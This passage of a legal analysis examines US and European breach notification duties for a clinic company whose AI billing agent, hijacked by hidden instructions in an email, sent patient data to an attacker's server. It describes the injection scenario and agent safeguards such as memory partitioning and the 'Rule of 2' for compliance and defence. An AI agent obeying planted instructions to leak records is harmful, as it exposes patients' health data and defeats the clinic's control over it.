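Until the end of 2025, California required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" but set no deadline in days. SB 446, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies 30 calendar days from discovering the breach or being notified of it. Companies that must send the attorney general a sample letter now have to do so within 15 calendar days of notifying residents. New York, Colorado and Florida also have 30-day limits, according to Moore & Van Allen's *California amends data breach notification requirements* (2025). Oklahoma's amended law, which took effect on the same day as California's, now requires companies to report breaches that affect 500 or more residents to the attorney general.

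California lets a company delay notice if a law enforcement agency asks it to wait, or "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and restore its systems. New York had a similar exception for determining the scope, but the New York State Senate's *NY SB 2659* (2025) removed it.

This difference matters to a company whose agent keeps poor logs. In New York it has to write to people by day 30 with whatever it knows, while in California it can argue for more time, but only as much as is "necessary". Waiting for prompts that the model provider has promised to send would probably qualify. A company that had not asked for the prompts would have a much weaker case.

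In California, a vendor that holds data for someone else must tell the data's owner "immediately following discovery" if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person acquired the data. The owner then has 30 days from that warning to notify residents (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement*, 2025). New York also requires the vendor to act immediately, and within 30 days at most, while Florida allows ten days.

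Notice can still take months to pass from a vendor to the people affected. Illuminate Education, which stores student records for California schools, noticed suspicious activity on 8 January 2022 and confirmed on 24 March that someone had got into its databases. About 12 days later, it began notifying the county education office. Families received letters dated 10 June, five months after the company first noticed the activity.

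As under the GDPR, the clinic's model provider probably does not have to warn anyone unless one of its employees recognises the stolen records. The company will have to rely on its contract to get the stored prompts, because the breach statute requires a vendor to report a breach but does not give the data's owner a right to the vendor's records.

### Personal information inside an AI system

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information much more broadly than the breach statute does. It gives residents rights over the data that larger businesses hold about them, such as the rights to see and delete it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, AB 1008, on 28 September 2024. Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that under the amendment, personal information can take abstract digital forms, including AI systems "capable of outputting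 personal information". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California legislative session roundup*.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether AB 1008 changed anything. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for the board of California's privacy agency, Mahoney (2024) said the bill underscored existing law. *CA AB 1008 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), from the technology industry group CCIA, called the bill's wording on AI inaccurate and objected that it never defined "AI systems".

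AB 1008 did not amend California's breach notification statute, which has its own definition of personal information. If a thief copies a model that has memorised a patient's record, the model may contain personal information under the CCPA. For breach notice, someone would have to show that the thief acquired, as computerized data, a name together with a data element listed in the statute, even though neither appears in the weights as readable text.

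The breach statute's wording leaves open whether a model counts as "computerized data". The statute defines genetic data as "any data, regardless of its format", and no other item in its list includes that phrase. A company could argue that format therefore matters for every other item. A patient could answer that "computerized data" was always broad enough to include a model. The question doesn't affect the clinic company, because its agent's memory is ordinary text with names in it.

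### When people can sue

Section 1798.150 of the Civil Code, part of the CCPA, lets consumers sue a business over stolen or leaked data. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code § 1798.150* (2026), they must show "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" of unencrypted data, and that the business's failure to maintain reasonable security caused it. Showing that an agent merely read the data would not be enough. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a consumer can recover the greater of actual losses or a fixed sum, which was originally $100 to $750 per incident and is now adjusted for inflation.

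The section is headed "Personal Information Security Breaches", but federal judges have begun to apply it to cases where nobody broke into a system. Skadden's *District Court Rulings Could Signal Expansion of California Consumer Privacy Right* (2025) describes two early cases, one against the bank Capital One, in which companies' websites allegedly passed customers' information to outside firms through cookies and similar trackers. On 27 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin let a similar claim proceed against the lender PHH Mortgage, which allegedly shared borrowers' financial information with Google and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *PHH Mortgage Stuck With Suit Over Disclosure of Consumer Data* (2026). JD Supra's *District Court's Ruling Could Signal New Wave of CCPA Litigation* reports that she found the section covers both intentional and negligent unauthorised disclosure and isn't limited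 to breaches by third parties.

That reasoning would fit a case about an AI agent fairly well, because a lender's agent that sends a borrower's details to the wrong company has disclosed them without a hacker. But these were rulings on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. They also left a gap over what counts as personal information. Section 1798.150 uses a narrow list much like the breach statute's, not the CCPA's general definition that AB 1008 amended, and Dinzeo (2026), in *CCPA private right of action may be broader than expected*, expects defendants to fight over that list next. In Troutman Pepper Locke's piece of the same title, the defence lawyer Dustin Taylor complains that courts are "just saying 'personal information' without looking at whether it fits".

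Lawsuits over AI tools have so far mostly relied on laws other than breach notification statutes. The rulings that Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed depended on wiretapping statutes. In one, a California federal court let a claim proceed over Invoca's software, which uses AI to analyse phone conversations. The court considered it enough that Invoca was able to use the recorded data for its own purposes. A suit accusing the AI search company Perplexity of forwarding private chats to Meta and Google could have tested similar questions, but the plaintiff dropped it within weeks, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*.

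In *Thele v. Google*, decided on 7 July 2026, the plaintiffs objected that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features in Gmail by default. According to Inside Class Actions, the court held that they could not sue in federal court by alleging what the tool could do, without facts showing that it had accessed or used their data. A patient whose summary sat in the clinic agent's memory would face the same problem if no record showed that the agent had opened it. She might do better in a California state court, where the federal rule on standing does not apply.

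The CCPA largely exempts medical information that HIPAA or California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) already protects, so section 1798.150 will seldom help a clinic's patients. The CMIA may help them more, because it allows $1,000 in nominal damages to each patient whose information a health care provider negligently released, even if the patient suffered no loss.

The California Supreme Court made such claims easier in the Illuminate case on 14 May 2026. All seven justices joined the opinion, according to a case summary by the law firm GMSR, *J.M. v. Illuminate Education, Inc*. Lower courts had required proof that an unauthorised person viewed the records. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and asked instead whether the information was "exposed to a significant risk of unauthorized access or use" (opinion in FindLaw's *J.M. v. Illuminate Education, Inc*). One of its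 reasons was that AI or automated cybercrime may let criminals misuse data "without anyone actually viewing the information".

The student who brought the case still lost, because he had not shown that Illuminate was a health care provider under the CMIA. He also could not sue over the late notice, because only a "customer" can, and the county education office had bought Illuminate's services. Patients who gave their details to a clinic to get treatment are its customers, so they could bring both kinds of claim against the clinic company, but they would find it much harder to sue its model provider.

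Under the new test, a patient's claim for damages and her right to notice depend on different standards. The breach statute requires notice if someone acquired the data or the company reasonably believes someone did. For a damages claim under the CMIA, a significant risk is enough. To assess that risk, the court suggested looking at the form, duration and extent of the breach and at what the company did to limit the harm. It also distinguished a thief who wants a computer from one who wants the data on it, and whoever wrote the instructions in the clinic's email wanted the data.

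### The Los Angeles patients

On a Monday, the agent contacted the attacker's server while its context held the data of 25 Los Angeles patients. On Wednesday, an employee read the log entry and the hidden instructions, which asked for patient records. The company has not seen the text that the agent sent, but it has good reason to believe that the attacker acquired the patients' names and insurance numbers. It has to write to them within 30 days of that Wednesday. It doesn't have to send the attorney general a copy, because only 25 patients are affected.

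The other 575 patients appear only in the agent's long-term memory. If the stolen text also included their summaries, the company has to write to all 600 patients and then send the attorney general a sample of the notice. The sample is required only when more than 500 Californians must be notified. If 100 of the 600 patients live in other states, only 500 are Californians, so the company doesn't have to send the sample, but it does have to check the laws of those other states.

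The company could use the model provider's stored prompts to determine which number is right, but the provider keeps them for only 30 days. Counting from the Monday of the attack, that period ends on a Wednesday, two days before the letters are due. A company that spends the first four weeks on its own logs might lose the best evidence.

Without the prompts, the company would have to decide what it reasonably believes about the 575 people. If the hidden instructions were for the agent to open its memory, the company should notify everyone. If they concerned only the current task, the company could defend notifying only the 25. California's statute is fairly lenient here, because missing evidence does not by itself create a reasonable belief that someone acquired the data, whereas HIPAA presumes a breach.

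That leniency can increase a company's liability in court. A hijacked agent with access to 600 summaries may have exposed all of them to a significant risk, regardless of what it sent. If a court found the company negligent, nominal damages under the CMIA would be $25,000 for 25 patients and $600,000 for 600.

The Los Angeles clinics may also have an earlier deadline. Section 1280.15 of California's Health and Safety Code requires licensed clinics to notify the state's Department of Public Health and the patient when the patient's medical information is accessed, used or disclosed without authorisation. This applies even if only one patient is affected. Both notices are due within 15 business days of detection, so the clinics would have three weeks from Wednesday, or longer if there are public holidays in that period.

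This rule also covers records that were viewed but not taken, so a licensed clinic may have to report records that its agent opened for an attacker but never sent. The department's regulations excuse a clinic that can show a low probability that the information was compromised, which is hard without logs. Penalties can reach $25,000 per patient, with a cap of $250,000 per reported event. Practices that doctors own and run generally need no clinic licence and fall outside the rule, so the company should check what licence each site holds.

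HIPAA does not override any of these state duties. Under section 1798.82(e), a covered entity whose letter fully meets the federal content requirements does not also have to follow California's rules on headings and wording. The rest of the section still applies to covered entities, including the 30-day deadline and the duty to send the attorney general a sample of the letter. The subdivision does not mention business associates. The clinic company can therefore send its Los Angeles patients a single letter that satisfies both laws, provided it meets California's deadline.

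## When HIPAA and the FTC's health rule require notice

California requires notice when a company reasonably believes that someone acquired the data. Under HIPAA, by contrast, a clinic that has improperly used or disclosed patient data must notify the patients unless it can show that the data were probably not compromised.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the federal rule, eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. The rule defines a breach as an "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information (PHI) that HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. It presumes that any impermissible event of this kind is a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" of compromise through a risk assessment.

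HHS's 2009 rule required notice only if the event posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm, and HHS replaced that test with the presumption in 2013, according to Mondaq's *New HIPAA Breach Notification Rule May Prove Costly for HIPAA Covered Entities*. A clinic that knew little about an incident could once argue that it saw no significant risk, but now its lack of information works against it.

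The rule covers only "unsecured" PHI, meaning data that an outsider could read. Data encrypted to HHS's specifications is exempt, but as under the GDPR, encryption will rarely help when the agent itself leaks the data.

### Breaches with no attacker

A clinic may use patient data for billing without asking the patient, but generally only the minimum necessary for the task. According to Mondaq, HHS clarified in 2013 that using more than the minimum may qualify as a breach. An agent that loads all 600 Los Angeles summaries to answer a question about one bill may therefore have caused a presumed breach just by loading them.

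The clinic could probably rebut the presumption, because the summaries never left systems whose operators have to protect them, but it would still need to do the assessment. An agent that retrieves too much on every task would create this work many times a day, and limiting what its search tool returns is much less work.

Outside tools are riskier. If the agent types a patient's name and diagnosis into a web search, the clinic has disclosed PHI to the search company. That disclosure is very likely impermissible unless a business associate agreement covers the search.

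### Showing a low probability of compromise

The risk assessment has to consider at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the data, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used the data or received them
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

**Nature of the data.** The billing agent's context held names, reasons for appointments and insurance numbers, which are about as sensitive as billing data gets. HIPAA might treat coded records more leniently than the GDPR does. Data is not PHI under HIPAA once the clinic has removed 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of a way to identify anyone from the rest. The clinic may keep a random code for each record and the key to those codes. But the 18 identifiers include insurance numbers and exact appointment dates, so replacing names with codes will seldom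 be enough to take an agent's notes outside HIPAA's definition of PHI.

**Recipient.** HHS's commentary on the 2013 rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, treats the risk as lower when the recipient has its own duty to protect privacy. That would help if the agent had sent a claim to the wrong insurer, but it doesn't help the clinic here because the recipient is whoever planted the instructions.

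**Acquisition or viewing.** According to Mondaq's *Healthcare Legal News* (2013), HHS refused to automatically exempt cases where a lost laptop is recovered and forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files. The owner can still assess the risk and may conclude that compromise is unlikely, but may not delay notice in the hope of getting the laptop back. For an agent, the closest equivalent to that analysis is a network record showing that the connection failed before any data left, which a log that gives only the destination doesn't show.

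The harder case is an agent that loads 600 records on an attacker's instructions and then fails to send them. No outsider has read the records, but HHS's 2016 ransomware guidance treats data as acquired once an attacker has taken control of them, and someone who directs an agent arguably controls what it loads. The analogy is loose, since ransomware locks the owner out and a hijacked agent does not. If the clinic can prove that the connection failed, it should be able to show a low probability of compromise, but it still has to do the assessment.

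**Mitigation.** A written assurance that data was deleted is useful from an insurer that received a misdirected file, but not from a criminal. The patients' insurers could limit fraud by issuing new insurance numbers, but the attacker would still have the reasons for the patients' appointments.

### Can software make a good-faith mistake?

Some events fall outside the definition of a breach, so they need no risk assessment. One exception covers unintentional access or use by "a workforce member or person acting under the authority" of the covered entity or business associate. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of their authority, and the access or use must not lead to improper use or disclosure. In HHS's 2009 example, a billing employee opens an email that a nurse sent him by mistake, tells the nurse and deletes it.

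An agent that retrieves the wrong Maria Garcia's record has made a similar mistake, but HIPAA defines a "person" as a human being or a legal entity. The clinic's best argument is that the billing clerk accessed the record, using the agent as a tool. This argument is fairly strong if the clerk started the task, but weaker if the agent was answering email overnight unsupervised. HHS does not appear to have addressed the question.

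Either way, the clinic loses the exception if the agent then quotes the wrong patient's diagnosis in a reply. The clinic also can't use the exception for the attack, because it covers acquisition, access and use, but not disclosure to an outsider.

Another exception covers an inadvertent disclosure between two people authorised to access PHI at the same organisation. It might apply if a clerk's agent sends a summary to the wrong colleague in the billing office, but it does not apply if the summary goes to another patient.

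### Model providers and business associate agreements

A model provider that receives PHI to do work for a clinic is a business associate. HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) applies the notice duties to business associates that access, use or disclose unsecured PHI, as well as to those that store it. A provider whose model reads an insurance number to draft a reply is using PHI, even if the provider deletes the text a second later. HHS exempts "conduits" such as postal services and internet carriers, but that exemption hardly applies to a company that processes the content.

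Sending prompts to the provider for billing is a permitted disclosure if the parties have signed an agreement that covers the product. The agreement must require the provider to safeguard the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. A clinic can sign an agreement and still use a feature that the agreement excludes, so coverage is worth checking.

A provider has the duties of a business associate even if nobody signed an agreement. The clinic is in a worse position, because every prompt containing PHI was an impermissible disclosure and is therefore presumed to be a breach. If the agent ran for a year without an agreement, the clinic has to account for every patient whose data it sent, even if there was no attack. HHS has penalised the same omission with older technology. In 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 after giving a vendor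 17,300 patients' X-rays and other data without an agreement.

A clinic without an agreement might argue that the provider's promise to store nothing brings the disclosure within a third exception, which applies when the clinic believes in good faith that the unauthorised recipient "would not reasonably have been able to retain such information". HHS's example is a misaddressed letter that the post office returns unopened.

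The letter is a weak comparison for a provider under zero data retention, because the addressee never had the contents. The provider's machines held readable text and could have stored it, but the provider chose not to. A clinic could reply that the exception requires only a reasonable belief, and that a setting that blocks storage supports one. That argument fails if the provider kept its usual 30-day log.

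Zero retention is more useful as evidence in a risk assessment. The clinic could cite a known recipient, a contract that restricts use of the data and the fact that no copy was kept. That may well be enough to show a low probability of compromise, though the clinic would still have violated the Privacy Rule by sending the data.

### When the 60 days start

A covered entity must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the entity knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence", which is a stricter test than the GDPR's test of awareness. If a diligent clinic would have checked Monday's alert on Monday, the period starts then, even if an employee first read it on Wednesday. Leaving an alert unread for six weeks could therefore use up most of the 60 days.

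Under the federal common law of agency, the law also treats the clinic as knowing what its workforce and legal agents know. The AI agent probably doesn't count, for the same reasons as under state law. A contractor can count if the clinic has the right to control how the contractor does the work. An IT firm that takes daily instructions from the clinic might qualify, but a large model provider on standard terms probably would not.

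Patients can wait twice as long for notice if the provider is an independent contractor rather than the clinic's agent. As a business associate, the provider has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to inform the clinic, which is the covered entity. If the provider is independent, the clinic's own 60 days start when it learns of the breach, which allows up to 120 days in total. If the provider is the clinic's agent, both periods start on the day the provider discovers the breach. A clinic can and should shorten the provider's period by contract.

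| Who must hear | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Every breach of unsecured PHI | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most |
| Prominent local media | More than 500 residents of one state | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most |
| HHS | 500 or more people | At the same time as patients |
| HHS | Fewer than 500 people | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |

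A clinic must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and 60 days is the outer limit. If it has all the facts in the first week, it cannot wait until the eighth. If misuse may be imminent, it can telephone patients in addition to sending written notice. A law enforcement official can ask for a delay, but an oral request can delay notice for no more than 30 days.

HHS enforces the notice deadline even when lateness is the only issue. In 2017 the Illinois hospital group Presence Health paid $475,000 after it lost paper schedules with the details of 836 patients and took more than 100 days to notify them.

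### The Los Angeles patients under HIPAA

The clinic company cannot show a low probability of compromise for the 25 patients whose data were in the context window, so it must write to all of them. It does not need to tell the media, and it can wait until after the end of the year to report the breach to HHS. The deadline for a breach discovered in 2026 is 1 March 2027.

If the stolen text also included the memory summaries, the number of affected patients rises to 600. The company must then notify HHS when it writes to the patients, and HHS lists breaches of that size on a public website. The company must also notify the media if more than 500 of the patients live in California. If exactly 500 live there and the other 100 live elsewhere, it doesn't have to notify the media, but it must still notify HHS because that threshold counts patients in all states.

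The company's log does not record whether the agent opened its memory. Notifying only 25 people is harder to defend under HIPAA than under California's breach statute, but how much harder depends on how broadly HIPAA's presumption of breach applies.

The company could argue that HIPAA presumes an improper use or disclosure is a breach, but does not presume that the use or disclosure happened. The company has evidence of a disclosure for 25 patients and none for the other 575, so under this argument it has no presumption to rebut for those 575.

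HHS could answer that the attack was one event and the improper disclosure has already happened. The company must assess the extent of the data involved, and it has the burden of showing that the disclosure was not a breach. If the agent could open all 600 summaries and the attacker asked for patient records in general, the company cannot show that the 575 were probably safe.

The second argument seems stronger on these facts. It would be weaker if the hidden instructions were limited to the current email thread, or if the agent had no permission to read its memory during that task, because the company would then have some evidence of its own.

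| What the company can prove | Patients to notify | Notice to HHS |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed before any data left | Probably none | Probably none |
| The text held only the current context | 25 | After the end of the year |
| The text included all the memory summaries | 600 | With the letters |
| Nothing about the text or the memory | 600, on the safer reading | With the letters |

Without the log, the company must send 575 more letters, the breach will be listed publicly, and the company may also have to notify the press. The provider's stored prompts could reduce the total to 25 letters, but the provider deletes those prompts about halfway through HIPAA's 60-day notice period.

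The Madrid patients might count too, because HIPAA's definition of PHI doesn't depend on nationality or residence. If a single legal entity runs both clinics, the totals could become 40 and 900. A separate Spanish subsidiary that does not bill American insurers would probably not be covered by the rule.

### What HHS has changed and what it has postponed

HHS does not appear to have published guidance on how the breach rule applies to AI agents, or announced a penalty under the rule in a case involving one. It did ask the health sector about AI more generally, and respondents wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support governance and help them evaluate tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

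The most relevant pending rule is HHS's January 2025 proposal to revise the HIPAA Security Rule, which sets the safeguards for electronic PHI. The proposal would require encryption, with few exceptions, and a written inventory of technology, which HHS expects to include AI software that handles PHI. A clinic could at least use that inventory to see which agents could reach which records.

HHS has since moved its projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classifies the rule as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and provider groups joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw it (Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). Although the rule is still too uncertain for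 clinics to plan around, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned it.

HHS published a revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. The revision could affect breach notices indirectly, because a disclosure that the Privacy Rule permits is not a breach. It will give patients their records faster and sets rules for sharing health data with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). More records may therefore end up with companies that HIPAA does not cover.

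### Health apps outside HIPAA

Suppose a Los Angeles patient copies her clinic records into an app that tracks her symptoms, reads data from her watch and answers questions through an AI agent. If the developer isn't working for a clinic or insurer, HIPAA doesn't cover its copy of the records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a separate rule for such cases.

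The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) applies to vendors of "personal health records", which are electronic health records that have the technical capacity to draw information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. An app with that capacity counts even if a particular user never connects one of the sources, such as a watch. The rule excludes HIPAA covered entities, and it excludes business associates to the extent that they act in that role.

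Under the FTC's rule, a breach occurs when someone acquires unsecured health information without the individual's authorisation. Deliberate sharing by the company can therefore count as a breach. The FTC applied the rule to GoodRx, a prescription discount service that allegedly passed users' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2023. The developer of Premom, an ovulation tracker, paid $100,000 over similar claims. If managers set an app's agent to send summaries to a marketing firm, this would probably be unlawful processing under the GDPR, while the FTC could treat it as a breach that requires notice.

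Sending prompts to a model provider can count as authorised without the user's separate consent. In the FTC's example of a medication app, the service provider must be necessary to the app or to something the user requested, and its contract must bar it from using the data for anything else. The app must also explain the sharing clearly and conspicuously in its privacy notice. A developer whose provider may train models on users' prompts would have trouble meeting these conditions.

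When someone gains unauthorised access to data, the FTC presumes that they acquired it unless the company has "reliable evidence" that they did not. A company can rebut the presumption if, for example, it recovers a lost laptop and forensic analysis shows that nobody accessed the data. Industry groups asked for exceptions like HIPAA's, but the FTC refused because Congress had provided none for this rule. The rule therefore has no exception for an agent's good-faith mistake. The developer would have to show that nobody without authorisation read or obtained the record, which again depends on the developer's logs.

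The deadlines largely match HIPAA's. The developer has at most 60 days to notify users, and must notify the FTC at the same time if 500 or more people are affected. It must also notify the media if at least 500 residents of a state are affected, while HIPAA's threshold is 501. The notice to users must identify or describe any third party that acquired their data, if the developer knows who it was.

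Two FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against the 2024 amendments to the rule because they thought the FTC had stretched the statute to cover almost any app with a link to health. They asked whether a gas station's loyalty app would qualify if the station sold pregnancy tests. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, but the amended rule was still in the federal code in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. Both dissenters accepted that the original rule covered GoodRx, which received prescription data from pharmacies. On their view, the rule would probably also cover an agent that imports medical records, but it might not cover a chatbot that only logs what a user eats.

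## What regulators have said about agent memory and logs

European and US breach laws do not mention AI agents, so a company has to apply their general wording to an agent's memory, with whatever help regulators have published. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has issued 71 pages of guidance that covers memory in detail. The guidance came out on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). Regulators in the Netherlands, Britain, France and Ireland also addressed agents during 2026. The Spanish guidance leaves open whether a company has a notifiable breach when patient data passes from one agent's memory into another's without leaving the company.

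### Working memory and shadow memory

The AEPD divides an agent's memory into two classes. One is working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, both within a task and from one session to the next. The long-term part of working memory can hold facts, past events that serve as examples, and rules for carrying out tasks. The clinic's billing agent might store a patient's insurer, an account of how it resolved her refused claim in March, and a rule to ask for the policy number first. Rules can also contain personal data, because an agent that writes its own can easily include a patient's name.

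The other class consists of logs of the whole system, each component, and every outside service the agent uses. The AEPD also calls these logs "shadow memory". The English version discusses them under the heading "Management report", but the heading in the Spanish original is "Memoria de gestión", or management memory.

Treating logs as memory means that if a patient asks for a copy of her data or wants it erased, the company has to be able to find that data in the logs as well as in the agent's notes. The AEPD values logs because they let a company audit what its agent did. It also warns that staff may misuse them, outsiders may obtain them in a breach, and someone may reuse the captured text to adjust a model.

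The guidance distinguishes a risk, which may or may not happen, from a "critical impact", which is certain. A log of everything employees ask the agent puts them under surveillance from the first day, even if nobody steals it and causes further harm.

### Four weaknesses

The AEPD lists four ways in which working memory can endanger personal data:

- **Relevance.** The agent stores things that a task doesn't need, or uses them for a different task. In the AEPD's example, a user supplies a password for one purpose and the agent finds it again when something else asks for credentials.
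- **Consistency.** Stored information is out of date, incomplete or contradictory. This includes the summaries that software makes when a task's history grows too long.
- **Retention.** The agent keeps more than the minimum about its users, the people it deals with, or third parties.
- **Integrity.** Someone plants text in memory that changes what the agent later concludes or does.

Of the four, only a failure of integrity corresponds directly to a type of breach under the GDPR. An outdated summary violates the duty to keep data accurate, but it isn't a breach, so the company has nothing to report. Excessive retention isn't a breach either, though it makes a later breach bigger, as the clinic's stored summaries could. Poor relevance has a similar effect because it puts data where a hijacked agent can find them.

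### One model for several activities

Companies often use the same model for unrelated work. The clinic company might use one provider account for billing, appointment reminders and job applications. The AEPD warns that the model's logs then contain prompts from all of this work, so a breach does more damage. An intruder could learn that a job applicant is also a patient, and why she saw a doctor. The risk is greater when an outside company runs the model.

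The AEPD recommends a selective "no log" policy. The shared model would record where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The controller would log the content separately for each activity.

A company that follows only half of this advice could end up worse off. If the clinic company had switched off the provider's storage without improving its own log, it would have had no way to tell whether 40 patients were affected or 900.

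### Where breaches appear in the Spanish guidance

The AEPD sorts threats by whether they arise from authorised or unauthorised processing. It puts illicit access to memory in the unauthorised group, including access to the logs of the agent, its components and the services it uses. An attacker can take a clinic's billing records from a log without getting into the billing database.

The AEPD also lists breaches among the threats from authorised processing. If nobody controls how an agent plans its work, the results may include "personal data breaches", along with excessive processing and inaccurate conclusions about people. This supports the broad reading of Article 4(12), under which an agent can cause a breach while acting within its permissions. The support is modest because the AEPD gives the item one line and doesn't explain it.

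The same group includes what the AEPD calls model leakage, in which an outsider asks many innocent-looking questions and pieces the answers together. No single reply sets off an alarm. The AEPD suggests monitoring patterns of questions over long periods, but does not discuss when such a leak becomes a breach that the company knows about. Under the EDPB's test, the 72 hours would presumably start when an employee connects enough of the answers to be reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

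The guidance also adopts the "Rule of 2", under which an agent may have at most two of three abilities without further safeguards: reading unchecked content, accessing sensitive data, and acting without human supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email, can open sensitive files and sends replies by itself, and concludes that this configuration should not be allowed. The clinic's billing agent has all three abilities. This does not affect whether the company must notify, but it would make it harder for the company to argue that its security was appropriate.

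The AEPD repeated the point for ordinary users in ten recommendations on 27 October 2026. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the agency accepts that no measure fully removes the risk of hidden instructions. It also tells users that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and deleting a connected app have different effects, and that asking an assistant to forget something is not the same as deleting it.

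### Who answers for each service the agent calls

To assign roles under the GDPR, the AEPD starts by asking what the relationship would be if the company did the same work without an agent. The company then has to check whether the software passes on anything extra. The results depend on what the agent sends or fetches:

| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up opening hours, with nothing that identifies the user | None under the GDPR |
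| Sends text without personal data to a service that saves context for an identifiable user | Processor |
| Sends personal data for translation, storage or analysis by a model | Processor |
| Sends a patient's treatment costs to her insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's platform, using the clinic's patient data | Processor |

Under Article 33(2), a translation service that leaks a patient's letter must warn the clinic. An insurer that loses the treatment cost data it received must assess and report its own breach, but the article does not require it to warn the clinic.

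The scheme works less well when an agent picks a service by itself. The GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor, and the AEPD does not want agents to accept terms on a company's behalf without some control. Suppose the billing agent finds a free translation site and pastes in a patient's letter. It would be hard to call the site a processor, because nobody has agreed to anything and its operator may use the text for any purpose. The clinic company would do better to treat the event as a possible unauthorised disclosure. The AEPD's solution is to restrict the agent to a catalogue of approved services.

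Lawyers differ over how much an agent changes. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) argues that adding one will often be a genuine change in the processing, so the company has to reassess its compliance. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* gives more weight to the AEPD's view that a well-designed agent can strengthen compliance. One of the AEPD's examples weighs against Osborne Clarke's reading. If an agent replaces an employee who books travel, and it queries the same services the employee did, the processing stays the same and needs no new legal basis.

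That example fits few real agents. Unlike an employee who books a flight, an agent often leaves a word-for-word record of its reasoning with a model provider. Osborne Clarke's reading seems better for the clinic's billing agent, which sends patient data to a provider and writes its own notes.

### Separated memory and plans for failure

The AEPD describes a range of ways to organise memory. At one extreme, everything goes into one store and the agent decides what to use. At the other, the company separates memory by activity, case and user. It can use physically separate stores, use strict partitions, or label entries and search by label. The AEPD leaves the choice to the company.

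Labels alone would not have helped the clinic company much if the agent chose which labels to search, because hidden instructions could have made it search them all. A partition enforced by the software would have helped far more. If the agent could have opened only the notes of the patient whose email it was answering, the company would not have needed to ask whether 860 other summaries had leaked.

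Companies can also switch off memory for risky parts of a task. The AEPD notes that this differs from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. It suggests expiring old entries and removing passwords the agent no longer needs.

On breaches, the AEPD advises companies to assume that failures will happen. By its count, Spanish citizens received an average of four breach notices each in 2025. It wants companies to include agents in their existing incident procedures and to set out who will act when an agent fails, what resources they will have, and how they will limit the damage and inform the people affected. It also suggests stopping an agent automatically when it opens or sends data in bulk, and requiring a user's express approval for bulk transfers.

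All of this guidance is sensible but general. It includes no worked example of a breach involving an agent and no advice on judging the risk when logs are incomplete, so the clinic company has to rely on the EDPB's examples of lost files and misdirected emails.

### The Netherlands, Britain, France and Ireland

Six days before the Spanish guidance, the Dutch authority (AP) warned against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. OpenClaw runs tasks for users, who give it full access to their computer, including email and files. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*, the AP cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. Separating the memory store achieves little with such an agent, because the agent can read everything its user can open. If a clinic employee installed one on a work laptop, an attacker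 might be able to reach personal data without using the agent's memory.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. The ICO calls the report "early thoughts" and lists uncertainty over controllers and processors among the new risks. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the chapter most relevant to breaches, it says that organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent. It warns that one false entry in memory can affect many later decisions. It also expects that connecting agents from different organisations could significantly increase the risk of breaches, because their approaches to security vary.

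The ICO imagines future agents that help data protection officers by detecting breaches, identifying the compromised data and suggesting what to do. It does not address when an organisation would become aware of a breach that only such an agent had noticed. This matters because the 72-hour limit, which also applies under the UK GDPR, starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach.

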